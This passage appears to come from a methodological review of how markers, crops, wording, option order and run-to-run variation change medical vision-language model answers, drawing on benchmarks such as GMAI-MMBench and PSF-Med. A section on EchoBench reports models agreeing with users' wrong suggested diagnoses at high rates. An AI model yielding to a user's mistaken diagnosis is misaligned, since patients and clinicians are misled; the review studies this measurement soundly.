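If there are several alternative markers, the numerator is an average over them. In the example, the difference in correctness is +1 for 15% of cases, −1 for another 15% and 0 for the rest, so its variance per case is 0.30. Correctness with the box has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Dividing each by 200 gives the variance of an average, but the 200s cancel in the ratio, so R = 0.30/0.21 ≈ 1.43.

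The paper interprets values of 1 or more as a sign that a new marker style perturbs accuracy at least as much as a new sample of test items would. That is misleading for the example, where R is well above 1 but the marker did not change accuracy at all. When the two accuracies are equal, the algebra reduces to

R = 2 × (1 − κ)

An R of 1 then corresponds to a kappa of 0.5. The ratio measures how much the results disagree case by case, and it should appear beside the accuracy difference.

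### Random variation between identical runs

Some answers change even when the input is identical. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Setting it to zero makes the model take the most probable token every time, but doesn't guarantee identical output. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives three reasons: graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the additions, a cloud service may send the same request to different hardware, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Research cited in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) traces part of the variation to changes in batch size, the number of requests the hardware processes together.

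Variation between repeated runs can be as large as the effects that researchers want to measure. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), Felizzi, Causio and colleagues ran a leading model twice at temperature zero on 60 medical exam questions with images, and the answers agreed on 57. Judgements close to a threshold vary more. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 43 video clips of children, and between 16% and 37% of the labels changed across repeated runs, depending on the set-up.

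Running each presentation at least twice shows how often answers change when the presentation stays the same, which can then be compared with how often they change between presentations. Ok and colleagues did this for text questions with reordered options. GPT-6.1 Sol gave different answers to 1.7% of questions when they repeated the same order and to 1.6% when they changed it, so the new order had no visible effect. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 16.8% and 21.0%. Without the same-order repeats, the full 21.0% could have been mistaken for an effect of reordering, although most of that change occurred without it.

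For markers, the corrected figure would be

excess disagreement = D(box, mask) − ½ × [D(box, box again) + D(mask, mask again)]

where D is the share of answers that differ between two runs. If 35% of answers differ between box and mask, 8% between two box runs and 10% between two mask runs, the excess is 26 percentage points. The subtraction has a simple justification. Suppose that for a given case the model picks option k with probability pₖ under the box and qₖ under the mask, and that runs are independent. Two runs then differ with probability 1 − Σpₖqₖ across markers, 1 − Σpₖ² for the box alone and 1 − Σqₖ² for the mask alone. Putting these into the formula gives

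excess = ½ × Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

which is zero only if the marker leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The squares make the excess a conservative figure. If a marker lowers the probability of "benign" from 90% to 60%, the excess for that case is only 9 percentage points.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked each text question 20 times unaltered and 20 times after a long passage of meaningless words, then measured how far its accuracy moved in either direction. They estimated how much movement chance alone would produce by drawing both sets of answers at random from the unaltered runs, and subtracted that estimate. After this correction, GPT-4.1's accuracy on individual questions in one general-knowledge test moved by an average of 4.3 percentage points, although its overall accuracy did not change.

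### Holding the question and the options still

The wording of a question needs as much control as the image, because medical models are sensitive to it. In *PSF-Med* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings of them. They used a language model to discard any rewording whose answer could differ from the original question's for some X-ray. Across nine models, rewording changed about 3% to 37% of answers, with the highest rate for RadFM, a 2023 model. Swapping in synonyms, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6–8% of answers, and restructuring the sentence changed 10–15%. Asking about presence differently, such as "Can X be identified?" instead of "Is there X?", changed 25–35%.

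A second language model agreed with the filter on 91.6% of 500 sampled pairs. The 8.4% disagreement rate is nearly as large as many of the measured flip rates, so some flips may come from questions whose meaning had changed.

The same model's flip rate can vary widely depending on how it is measured. PSF-Med reports a rate of 6.7% per rewording for MedGemma-4B on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, report 42.9% for the same model on 98 questions from the same collection. They counted a question as flipped if any of five rewordings changed the answer, which explains part of the gap, but the questions and the filtering also differed.

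In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues varied medical questions at the level of single words, whole sentences and overall phrasing. The accuracy of one version of LLaVA-Med, a 2023 model family, fell from 79.8% to 63.9% on closed questions derived from VQA-RAD. The researchers measured inconsistency with the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the results from their mean, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Dividing by the mean gives a less accurate model a worse coefficient for the same spread, so the coefficient reflects accuracy as well as consistency.

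These effects are large enough to hide the effect of a marker or be mistaken for it. The nodule questions in the first section changed from "in the right upper lobe" to "in the box" when the box appeared. A controlled test would ask about the right upper lobe on both the plain and the boxed slice to isolate the effect of the box. It could then ask about "the nodule in the box" on the same boxed slice to isolate the effect of the wording.

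The order of the answer options can also change a model's answer. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, asked MedGemma whether each of 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. It was right 56% of the time when "pneumonia" was option A and 75% when it was option B. In a marker experiment, both presentations in a pair should list the options in the same order, because shuffling them separately would add answer changes that the marker didn't cause. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with the options in other orders, ideally with every option appearing equally often in every position.

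Comparing the content of the chosen options, rather than their letters, is also important. A model that always picks A looks perfectly consistent when the options stay in a fixed order. Rotating them reveals this habit because the content of the model's answer then changes every time.

### Refusals, unreadable answers and free text

In PSF-Med, between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses were too ambiguous or off-topic to classify as yes or no, and Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded them. Excluding responses is risky in a paired comparison because a marker may cause refusals, and researchers would then discard the cases where it affected the model's response.

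McLaughlin and colleagues show how much a model's score can depend on how refusals are counted. When they asked the general model Gemma directly whether pneumonia was present, 15% of its answers were right, 1% were wrong and 84% were refusals. Its F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of real pneumonias found, was 93 when refusals were excluded and 15 when they were counted as errors. A paired test can avoid this problem by treating "refused" and "unreadable" as separate categories. It can then report how many cases changed from one definite answer to another and how many moved into or out of a refusal.

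Free-text answers need to be sorted into medical categories before they are compared, because differences in wording are common and often harmless. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol worked as an agent on medical questions that included images. Across five identical runs, its written answers matched exfor 30% of questions, but its score was the same for 71%. Similar wording can also hide a serious difference. "The nodule is benign" and "The nodule is malignant" share three of their five distinct words, so a word-overlap measure like V2R-Bench's token stability would give them 0.6 out of 1.

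Simple programs find a model's answer by searching for keywords, which works for short answers but can fail when a reply mentions several diagnoses before choosing one. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) gives an example from bowel tissue images. The researchers had searched the whole response for labels when scoring competing results, but not when scoring their own method. When they applied the same rule to both, their method's advantage at an outside hospital disappeared.

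A language model can sort the replies instead. In McLaughlin and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 labelled every reply correct, incorrect or refused. But an automatic judge adds random variation. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), a judge called RadMatch gave the same score in all five runs to only 10% of report pairs at its default settings, and to 82% at temperature zero. For a marker experiment, researchers should fix the categories in advance, hide from the judge which presentation produced each answer, and have a clinician check a sample. Scoring the same replies twice shows how many apparent flips come from the judge.

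### Consistency without using the image

A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent, with a flip rate of zero. On a test where "yes" is correct for 81% of questions, its accuracy is 81% under every marker, so its consistent accuracy and worst-presentation accuracy are also 81%. Its kappa on correctness is 1, the best possible value, because the model is right and wrong on the same cases every time.

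Some medical models come close to this. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan report that LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, had a flip rate of just 1.5% under rewording on a set of Spanish chest X-rays. In 98.5% of cases, its answer stayed the same across all the rewordings and also when they removed the image. Its accuracy was 82.6%, barely better than the 81% it would have scored by always answering "yes".

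Sadanandan and Behzadan call an answer image-reliant if it changes when the image is removed. This test exposes models that ignore the image, but it also underrates good ones. A model that read every X-ray perfectly and guessed "yes" when it had no image would keep 81% of its answers on this test set, because "yes" is the correct answer to 81% of the questions. The test also misses changes in confidence. Removing the image did shift LLaVA-Rad's probabilities, but rarely enough to change its answer.

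Testing a model on pairs of images with different correct answers avoids the problem of lucky guesses. *VisualFLIP* (2026), a test of general image reasoning, alters the decisive detail in a picture so that the correct answer changes. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs where the model gets both images right. Among pairs where it gets at least one right, the collapse rate is the share where it gives the same answer to both. On yes/no pairs, a model that always answers "yes" has a pair accuracy of 0% and a collapse rate of 100%.

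When researchers hide a finding without replacing it, the right response is usually to withdraw the answer, as with the UNSURE option in Khoramfar and colleagues' brain scans. A simple measure of sensitivity is then

sensitivity to removed evidence = cases correct before removal and UNSURE after it / cases correct before removal

A model that always says "yes" scores zero on sensitivity. Counting any changed answer as sensitivity would be too generous, because a model that answers yes/no questions by coin toss would change half its answers when the finding disappeared. It would also change half of them when a box became an outline, so a report on consistency should give both the flip rate and the sensitivity, measured on the same cases.

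## Accuracy with whole images, boxes, masks and contours

Chen and colleagues built the GMAI-MMBench benchmark from 284 datasets of medical images and tested 50 models on about 26,000 questions. They reported that accuracy was highest with contours, slightly lower with masks, clearly lower with whole images, and lowest with boxes. They took this as evidence that models are not robust to the way a region is shown. But the four formats were tested with different questions and mostly different images, so the ranking doesn't show that a model would change its answer if somebody redrew the marker on one scan.

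### Scores at the four levels

The levels reflect the kinds of dataset the team collected. Classification datasets, which label an image as a whole, became whole-image questions. Detection datasets, which put a box around each object, became box questions. Segmentation datasets, which record each object's exact pixels, became both mask and contour questions. The team selected up to 30 cases for each correct answer. GPT-4o drafted the question templates, and people reviewed them.

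The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level. The averages are plain means of the 50 models' published scores.

| | Whole image | Box | Mask | Contour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 12,942 | 1,715 | 5,587 | 5,587 |
| Random guessing | 28.9 | 24.6 | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Average of 50 models | 36.0 | 24.3 | 33.2 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.2 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 56.6 | 54.8 |
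| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 44.3 | 26.6 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| MedDr (medical) | 45.1 | 28.1 | 44.0 | 42.6 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Even for these models, the raw numbers only partly match the published summary. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored lower on whole images than on masks or contours, but 38 of the 50 models scored higher on whole images than on either.

Subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing restores the published order. Guessing works better on whole images because more of those questions have only a few options. One question about an abnormality has only the options "osteoporotic bone" and "healthy bone", so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the models beat guessing by 11.2 percentage points with contours, 10.3 with masks and 7.0 with whole images. With boxes, they did 0.3 points worse than guessing.

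Boxes gave the lowest raw score for 46 of the 50 models, and 17 models did worse with them than random guessing. With 1,715 questions, sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. The lead of contours over masks is much less certain. It averages 0.2 points in raw accuracy, and masks lead slightly when InstructBLIP-7B and Emu2-Chat are excluded. GPT-4o's 0.6-point advantage with contours could easily be due to chance.

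### Different images, tasks and wrong options

The whole-image questions cover 13 types of imaging and 474 different answers. More than a third of these questions come from one collection, RadImageNet. The mask and contour questions cover 36 types of imaging but only 188 answers, and the box questions cover three types and 59 answers. None of the boxed images are CT or MRI scans, so the CT nodule from the first section could appear in this benchmark with a mask or a contour but not with a box.

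The tasks also differ. In Chen and colleagues' published examples, questions about recognising an organ always come with a mask or contour, while questions about grading disease severity always use a whole image. GPT-4o identified organs in the chest correctly 66% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. It scored 34% on severity grading, barely above the 32% for guessing. Naming a shaded organ is probably easier than deciding how advanced a disease is, and shading the diseased area would not necessarily help with grading.

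The wrong options also come from different places. For a whole image, they are other labels from the same dataset, because an option borrowed from another dataset could be correct by accident. For example, a dataset of eye photographs might be labelled only for pathological myopia, a severe form of short-sightedness, although some of the eyes also have diabetic damage. For marked regions, the wrong options come from a pool shared by all questions with the same type of imaging, task and granularity.

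This could make whole-image questions harder. A glaucoma dataset may require a model to make the fine distinction between "early glaucoma" and "advanced glaucoma". But diagnosis questions about marked regions on CT share one pool of answer options for all organs. A kidney tumour could therefore be a wrong option for a spot in the lung, and a model could rule it out from the rest of the slice without examining the marked area. The number of wrong options also varies from one to four. Subtracting the score expected from guessing corrects for this, but not for how similar the options are.

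Refusals may also lower accuracy at some levels more than at others, because the team counted a reply as wrong if they could not extract an option from it. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.6% on recognising attributes of an image, where guessing would give 38%, so it presumably failed to choose an option for most of these questions. It also scored far below chance on counting and on recognising the stage of an operation. The published examples of all three tasks use whole images. If all the questions do, replacing these three scores with chance would raise Claude's whole-image accuracy from 32% to about 36%, which is above its 34% for contours. Claude's lower score on whole images than on contours may therefore reflect which questions it declined to answer.

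### Why the box questions are unusual

The 1,715 box questions all come from eight detection datasets, and 635 of them come from SARAS-MESAD, a set of frames from endoscopic surgery. For these, the models have to identify what the surgeon is doing. GPT-4o scored 22.9% on surgeon actions, slightly below the 24.2% for guessing, and the best of the 50 models, Gemini 1.5, scored 27.7%. A still frame shows where an instrument is but not how it is moving, so some of these questions may be unanswerable whatever marker is used.

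Leaving them out would raise GPT-4o's box accuracy from 36% to about 44%. That is still the lowest of its four scores, but the gap to the whole-image score shrinks from 17 points to about 10. Two of the remaining datasets, with 210 cases each, also involve unusual tasks, since they concern surgical tools and the visual artefacts that spoil endoscopy images. The low box score is therefore weak evidence about how a model would handle a boxed tumour on a CT scan.

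### Masks and contours on the same images

Masks and contours probably share the same images. Both levels have 5,587 questions, with the same number of imaging types and answers. Every segmentation dataset also contributes an even number of cases, as it would if each case appeared twice. The clearest sign is that the breakdown by task adds up to 20,244 questions, exactly 5,587 fewer than the benchmark's total of 25,831. This would happen if the team had counted each segmented case once in the breakdown. Chen and colleagues do not say outright that they drew the same cases both ways, but these numbers are hard to explain otherwise.

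If so, this is the only comparison in the benchmark that resembles a paired design, and average accuracy was almost the same in both conditions. The two exceptions are InstructBLIP-7B, which scored 29.1% with contours and 21.8% with masks, and Emu2-Chat, which scored 36.5% and 27.6%. Shading the region may have made the images harder for these models to interpret.

Even in this comparison, the questions changed along with the marker. The team drew each question's wording and wrong options at random from separate pools for masks and contours. The scores for random guessing differed (22.9% and 22.2%), which confirms that the options were not identical. The answers could also differ even though average accuracy was similar.

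### Benchmarks with newer models

The results table on Chen and colleagues' website lists the same 2024 models and gives scores only by task. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with a similar structure, tests 21 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, and scores whole-image, masked and boxed classification separately. The team found high error rates across all models and tasks.

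The separate scores have the same weakness as those from 2024. D'Cunha and colleagues combined 250 classification datasets, 84 segmentation datasets and 76 detection datasets, so a difference in scores between masked and boxed questions may come from the datasets. They caution against treating the difference in scores between the public and private parts of their test as a pure measure of difficulty, because the two parts draw on different sources. The same caution should apply to comparisons between their levels of granularity.

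*Sage-Med* (2026), which presents a new medical model and compares it with 77 others, found that making models larger mainly improved their handling of text and did less for their perception of medical images. Step-by-step reasoning did not close that gap. The new model averaged 58% on 31 public benchmarks with images. These results don't distinguish boxes from masks, but they suggest that newer models could still make many errors that depend on how an image is presented.

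### Agreeing with a wrong suggestion

A second result about granularity concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. For *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to 2,122 diagnosis questions from GMAI-MMBench in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In one version, a physician cites more than 15 years of experience, and in another, a patient mentions a friend whose scan looked exactly the same. They wrote 90 such prompts and tested 24 models at temperature zero.

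They measured the effect with the sycophancy rate:

sycophancy rate = cases where the model picks the user's wrong option / all cases

GPT-4.1 had a rate of 59%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46% and LLaVA-Med v1.5 almost 99%. The team had kept only prompts that worked in preliminary tests, so ordinary remarks from users might have less influence. Models agreed with the user most often on boxed images, then on whole images, and generally less often on contours and masks.

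The rate overstates the effect of the suggestion because it includes cases where the model would have picked that wrong option anyway. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and also report an answer change rate, the share of cases in which the suggestion changed the model's answer. Combining the two rates shows roughly how large the problem is. If an answer matches the suggestion, either the model moved to it or it had chosen that option from the start. Therefore

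share already on the suggested option ≥ sycophancy rate − answer change rate

For LLaVA-Med, this means that in at least 28% of cases (98.8% − 70.7%) the model already preferred the wrong answer that the user then suggested. For GPT-4.1, the minimum is about 9%.

The overlap can create differences between levels even if a model is equally easy to sway on all of them. Suppose the model answers 60% of questions correctly without a suggestion, and switches to the suggested option in half of the cases where it had not already chosen it. With two options, every wrong answer is the suggested one, so the sycophancy rate is 40% + ½ × 60% = 70%. With five options and errors spread evenly, the model already chooses the suggested option in only 10% of cases, so the rate is 10% + ½ × 90% = 55%, which is 15 points lower. Whole-image questions in the full benchmark have fewer options on average than masked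 ones, so this could explain part of the difference between those levels.

### Less detail or harder questions

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the user's hint with boxes and whole images because these provide less contextual detail, but the order of the results doesn't fit this explanation. A boxed image contains everything in the plain image except the pixels under the line, and also shows where to look. If missing detail caused sycophancy, boxes should have done at least as well as whole images, but they did worse. Masks also did better than boxes, although their tint hides some detail inside the region.

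A better version of the explanation would be based on location. Masks and contours show the exact extent of a region, an advantage Yuan and colleagues mention in their appendix, and this could explain why these two levels had the lowest rates. But a box also gives more information about location than a plain image, so whole images should still have had the highest rate. The explanation works only if boxes also do some harm of their own, which this experiment can't test.

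Differences in difficulty are a simpler explanation. As the probability formula in the second section showed, a model that gives two diagnoses similar probabilities needs only a small push to change its answer. Models were least accurate on boxes in the original benchmark, so they may well be easier to sway on them too. The results by medical department support this explanation. Sycophancy rates were lower in departments where the models were more accurate, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the models' knowledge of each field.

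The type of imaging could have a similar effect. GPT-4.1 agreed with the wrong suggestion on 88% of endoscopy questions and 73% of X-ray questions, compared with 53% for CT and 39% for the largest group of MRI scans. In the full benchmark, 95% of the boxed images are endoscopy frames or X-rays, and none are CT or MRI. Questions about boxed images would therefore have a high rate of agreement even if the boxes had no effect. But the boxes may also have raised the endoscopy and X-ray rates, since those rates include the boxed questions.

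One published example of a boxed question is hard because its answer options overlap. The model sees an endoscopy image with a marked square and has to choose between Barrett's oesophagus, high-grade dysplasia, cancer and a polyp. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet, and dysplasia, a precancerous change, can develop within it, so a user who suggests Barrett's may be partly right. The options would still overlap if the model were given the whole image or a precise contour of the same area.

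Difficulty fits these results better than lack of detail, but the evidence is indirect. The department results are correlations, and EchoBench does not independently confirm the 2024 ranking because it reuses the same benchmark's questions. Separating the effect of the marker from that of difficulty would require a paired design that tests the same question on the same image with different markers. The segmentation data in GMAI-MMBench would already allow this, since a box can be drawn from the outermost pixels of a mask.

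## The same region shown with different markers and crops

Several research teams have shown models the same medical image with different markers. This rules out differences in difficulty between images, which made the GMAI-MMBench scores hard to interpret. Most report accuracy for each marker but no flip rates, so their results usually don't show how many individual answers changed.

### Adding a marker to a plain image

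In *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology*, Denner, Bujotzek and colleagues (2025) marked findings on chest X-rays from four public collections with boxes, circles and arrows. The circle was an ellipse around the box, and the arrow ran from the centre of the image to the centre of the finding. They also cropped the images, keeping at least a fifth of the width and height so that some surroundings remained.

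The two models tested, BiomedCLIP and BMCA-CLIP, match images to text and were trained on millions of figures and captions from medical articles. They matched each X-ray against a list of sentences such as "A chest X-ray with signs of pneumothorax".

The team compared the presentations by AUROC. For one finding, this is the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the finding a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Where a collection has several findings, the table shows the average over all of them:

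| | PadChest-GR | VinDr-CXR | NIH14 | JSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, plain | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.550 |
| Crop | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.758 | 0.508 |
| Arrow | 0.726 | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.548 |
| Box | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.760 | 0.519 |
| Circle | 0.775 | 0.727 | 0.762 | 0.555 |
| BMCA-CLIP, plain | 0.604 | 0.589 | 0.624 | 0.484 |
| Crop | 0.728 | 0.606 | 0.701 | 0.548 |
| Arrow | 0.709 | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.517 |
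| Box | 0.789 | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.502 |
| Circle | 0.783 | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.505 |

Every marker and every crop raised the score on the first three collections. The largest gain was 0.185, from drawing a box on the PadChest-GR images for BMCA-CLIP. On JSRT, where the task is to tell malignant lung nodules from benign ones, both models' scores stayed close to what guessing would give. JSRT has only 100 malignant and 54 benign nodules, so each score has a standard error of about 0.05, and chance could explain all the differences in the last column.

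A marker's location probably helps more with the first three collections than with JSRT. In those three, the model chooses among 8 to 19 kinds of finding, and the marker's position and size narrow the choice. A large box over the heart suggests an enlarged heart, whatever the pixels inside it look like. In JSRT, a nodule's position reveals much less about whether it is cancer. The gains may therefore come more from knowing where the finding is than from judging the tissue better.

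Small findings benefited most, which fits this explanation. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) suggests a likely reason. BiomedCLIP's code for the whole X-ray had lost much of the information about small lesions, but its codes for the patches inside the lesion's box still contained it. Using the patch codes instead raised the AUROC by 0.212 on average.

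Boxes also help on CT scans, though not for every task. In *CT-Bench*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,850 multiple-choice questions about lesions and tested models with and without a box on the slice. BiomedCLIP's average accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.0% with boxes. The two averages may not cover the same tasks, because one of the seven tasks is to pick the box that contains the lesion, which is impossible without boxes.

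Across the models, boxes helped with choosing a description of the lesion or its attributes. They made little difference to finding the image that matched a description and had mixed effects on estimates of lesion size. Two senior radiologists and a junior doctor also did worse without boxes, so some of the questions are probably unclear on a plain slice, for instance because it shows several lesions. Part of the models' gain would then come from the boxes clarifying those questions.

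Huang and colleagues counted individual changes. They built a set of 2,494 questions with four diagnostic tasks:

- whether a breast lesion on ultrasound is benign or malignant
- whether a chest X-ray shows COVID-19, another lung infection or neither
- whether a bowel polyp is neoplastic, meaning an abnormal growth that may become cancer
- whether a kidney lesion on CT is a tumour or a cyst

A version of Qwen3.5-9B that they had trained on similar questions answered once from the plain image and once with an accurate mask overlay as a second picture. As a control, the model wrote two answers from the plain image and chose between them. The table gives the changes as percentages of all questions, for two of the tasks and for questions from SLAKE, an older radiology test set:

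| | Chest X-rays | Polyps | SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay: wrong to right | 8.1 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Overlay: right to wrong | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Control: wrong to right | 3.8 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Control: right to wrong | 3.3 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

On SLAKE, the overlay raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, but 11.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Judging by the control, many of these changes would have happened without the overlay. For polyps, right-to-wrong changes were equally common with and without the overlay, while wrong-to-right changes were nearly twice as common with it. On chest X-rays and SLAKE, about two more answers per hundred became wrong with the overlay than in the control. An accurate overlay can therefore do some harm, but considerably less than the raw right-to-wrong rates suggest.

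### Referring to the marker in the question

The text that accompanies a marker can matter as much as the marker itself. Denner and colleagues repeated their tests with a phrase such as "indicated by a red circle" added to each sentence, and they conclude that this helped in most cases. However, across all seven image sets in their four collections, mentioning the box raised BiomedCLIP's score and lowered BMCA-CLIP's, mostly by about 0.01 or less.

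The wording made a much bigger difference in *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models can tell where organs are relative to each other. The team asked questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" about 4,878 abdominal CT slices. They randomly rotated and flipped the slices so that models could not answer from textbook anatomy. The correct answer was yes for half the questions and no for the rest.

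All four models, GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, are now dated, and they scored about 50% on the plain slices, no better than guessing. The team then marked the centres of both organs with numbers, letters or coloured dots and added the labels to the question, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" Even with the best marker for each model, accuracy was between 51% and 60%.

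When researchers removed the organ names and asked "Is the letter A below the letter B?", GPT-4o scored above 85% with letters, and Pixtral reached 76% with dots. The images had not changed, so the organ names must have been interfering.

Wolf and colleagues suspected that the names led the models to answer from general knowledge of anatomy. To check this, they rescored the answers to the left/right questions on the plain slices against where the organs normally are in the body. GPT-4o's answers matched the image in 50.6% of cases and normal anatomy in 75.7%. For Pixtral, the figures were 50.8% and 57.4%. The other two models showed little or no such pattern. They also had trouble comparing markers on a blank white background, which suggests a more general weakness in judging positions.

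When the question leaves out the organ names, the model only has to compare the positions of two letters, which it could do without recognising a kidney. High scores on that question therefore do not show that markers solve the medical problem. The markers also came from a segmentation program that already had the coordinates of both organs, so comparing those coordinates would answer the question without a vision-language model. A doctor would ask about the kidney and the stomach by name, and the markers helped little with that question.

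### One mask drawn in 12 ways

Huang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of marker matters when the location stays the same. They took one accurate mask for each image, drew it in 12 ways, and asked GPT-5.6 the same question each time. The model received the plain image alongside the drawing, so even a crop did not take any evidence away. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a translucent overlay:

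| | Breast ultrasound | Chest X-ray | Polyps | Kidney CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | +0.8 | +6.0 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Cyan outline | +1.6 | +4.3 | −4.0 | +1.7 |
| Filled outline | +1.6 | +2.7 | −3.0 | −1.3 |
| Box | −0.8 | +6.3 | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Circle | −1.6 | +8.3 | −6.5 | +0.3 |
| Crosshair | −3.9 | +7.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Arrow | −3.1 | −2.0 | −5.5 | −2.3 |
| Calipers | −0.8 | +14.7 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
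| Crop | −4.7 | +9.7 | −7.5 | −6.0 |
| Inset | −0.8 | +5.0 | −3.5 | +1.0 |
| Mask without image | +0.8 | +3.3 | −1.5 | −3.7 |

These figures set a minimum for how often the choice of marker decided whether an answer was right. On the chest X-rays, accuracy was 16.7 points higher with calipers than with an arrow, so at least 16.7% of the questions were answered correctly with calipers but not with an arrow. By the same reasoning, the minimum was 7.7% for kidney CT, 7.5% for polyps and 6.3% for breast ultrasound. The true shares could be much higher, because gains and losses cancel in the totals. On three other question sets, where a segmentation program supplied the masks, the minimum was between 3% and 6%.

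The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but many of the small ones could be. All the changes for chest X-rays and kidney CT are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests that the team used samples of 300 questions. If so, calipers produced 44 more correct answers than the overlay on the X-rays, and McNemar's statistic would be 44² / (b + c). Since b + c cannot exceed 300, the statistic would be at least 6.45, which is significant (p ≈ 0.01) no matter how many answers changed. For breast ultrasound, a change of 1.6 points is only two questions out of 128.

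It is unclear why calipers did so well on the X-rays. The masks there cover the entire lungs, because the dataset has no outlines of infected tissue for patients without COVID-19, so the calipers marked the two ends of the lungs' longest axis rather than an abnormality. Outlines, boxes, circles and crosshairs, which leave the lungs clear, did better than an overlay, which tints all the tissue that matters for the diagnosis. The tint may not be the reason, because an arrow also leaves most of the lung clear and did worse than the overlay, and the model also had access to the untinted original in every case.

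Huang and colleagues suggest that calipers lead the model to measure. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate that effect from the others. Testing calipers at random positions on the same X-rays would show whether the marked distance matters.

### What a crop adds and removes

Crops gave the least consistent results. In tests by Denner and colleagues, cropping raised scores on three of the four X-ray collections, but a box or a circle usually raised them more. On NIH14, however, BMCA-CLIP scored 0.701 with the crop and 0.678 with the circle. The team suggests that crops do worse because they remove the rest of the chest, which may be needed for the diagnosis.

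Loss of context cannot fully explain why crops do badly, because they also did badly in the experiment with 12 drawings, where GPT-5.6 could still see the full image. The crop was the worst of the 12 for breast ultrasound, polyps and kidney CT, but the second best for the chest X-rays, where a crop to the mask still contained both lungs.

The inset shows almost the same content as a plain image followed by a separate crop, but in one picture. Accuracy with the inset was 7 points higher on kidney CT and about 4 points higher on breast ultrasound and polyps, but 4.7 points lower on the chest X-rays. The arrangement of the pictures may therefore affect answers even when the model can see the same tissue.

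Results from everyday photographs help explain why crops can be useful. *InCue* (2026) found that adding a crop of the relevant region to the full picture raised accuracy. A crop of the same size from elsewhere in the picture added at most 1.6% on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs. The gain therefore came from showing the right region, not just from giving the model more image.

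*InCue* also compared crops from the full-resolution photograph with crops from the smaller version that the model had already received. Crops from the smaller version add no new detail, but they still provided a median of 85% of the benefit of full-resolution crops. The model therefore already had most of the information it needed but wasn't using it. Cropping can correct this when the object is small and the photograph is busy. It should help less when the model has already located the lesion but has difficulty telling a tumour from a cyst.

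### Line width, colour, labels and compression

Smaller changes to a marker also affect the results. When Denner and colleagues widened a red line on the PadChest-GR images, AUROC averaged over both models and all three markers fell from 0.760 at a width of 1 to 0.735 at 5 and 0.709 at 10. A thicker line is easier to see but covers more of the lung, and the covered tissue seems to have mattered more for these models.

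Colour had a smaller effect, with averages ranging from 0.737 for white to 0.760 for red. However, BiomedCLIP scored higher with a green circle (0.794) than with a red one (0.783).

The team used the same PadChest-GR test images to pick the best setting for its main experiment, a thin red line, and to measure the gain of 0.185. This can exaggerate a gain, but it was not a serious problem here, because the gain was 0.175 and 0.178 on the two other parts of the collection.

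The marker's size and position did not have to be exact. With changes of up to 25%, shrinking the marker usually lowered the score and enlarging it often raised the score, perhaps because a tight line covers the edge of the finding. Moving the marker by up to 25% gradually lowered the score, but the score stayed higher than for the plain image.

The most detailed comparison of marker styles uses everyday photographs. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* introduced VPBench, a test set with two tasks. In one, the model says which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In the other, it matches a marked point on one object to the same part of a similar object in a second photograph. The default marker is a small red circle with a label above it. The researchers tested nine models with 16 other styles, which varied the colour, shape, size and label.

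The marking style changed accuracy by up to 21 percentage points on the same questions, and for each model, at least one style made a statistically significant difference. Changing the marker's size or the label's layout generally had a larger effect than changing the marker's colour or shape. Shrinking the label text lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the matching task by more than 10 points and moved it from third place to sixth. On the depth task, Llama 4 Scout was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers but less accurate with blue ones. No style was best or worst for all nine models.

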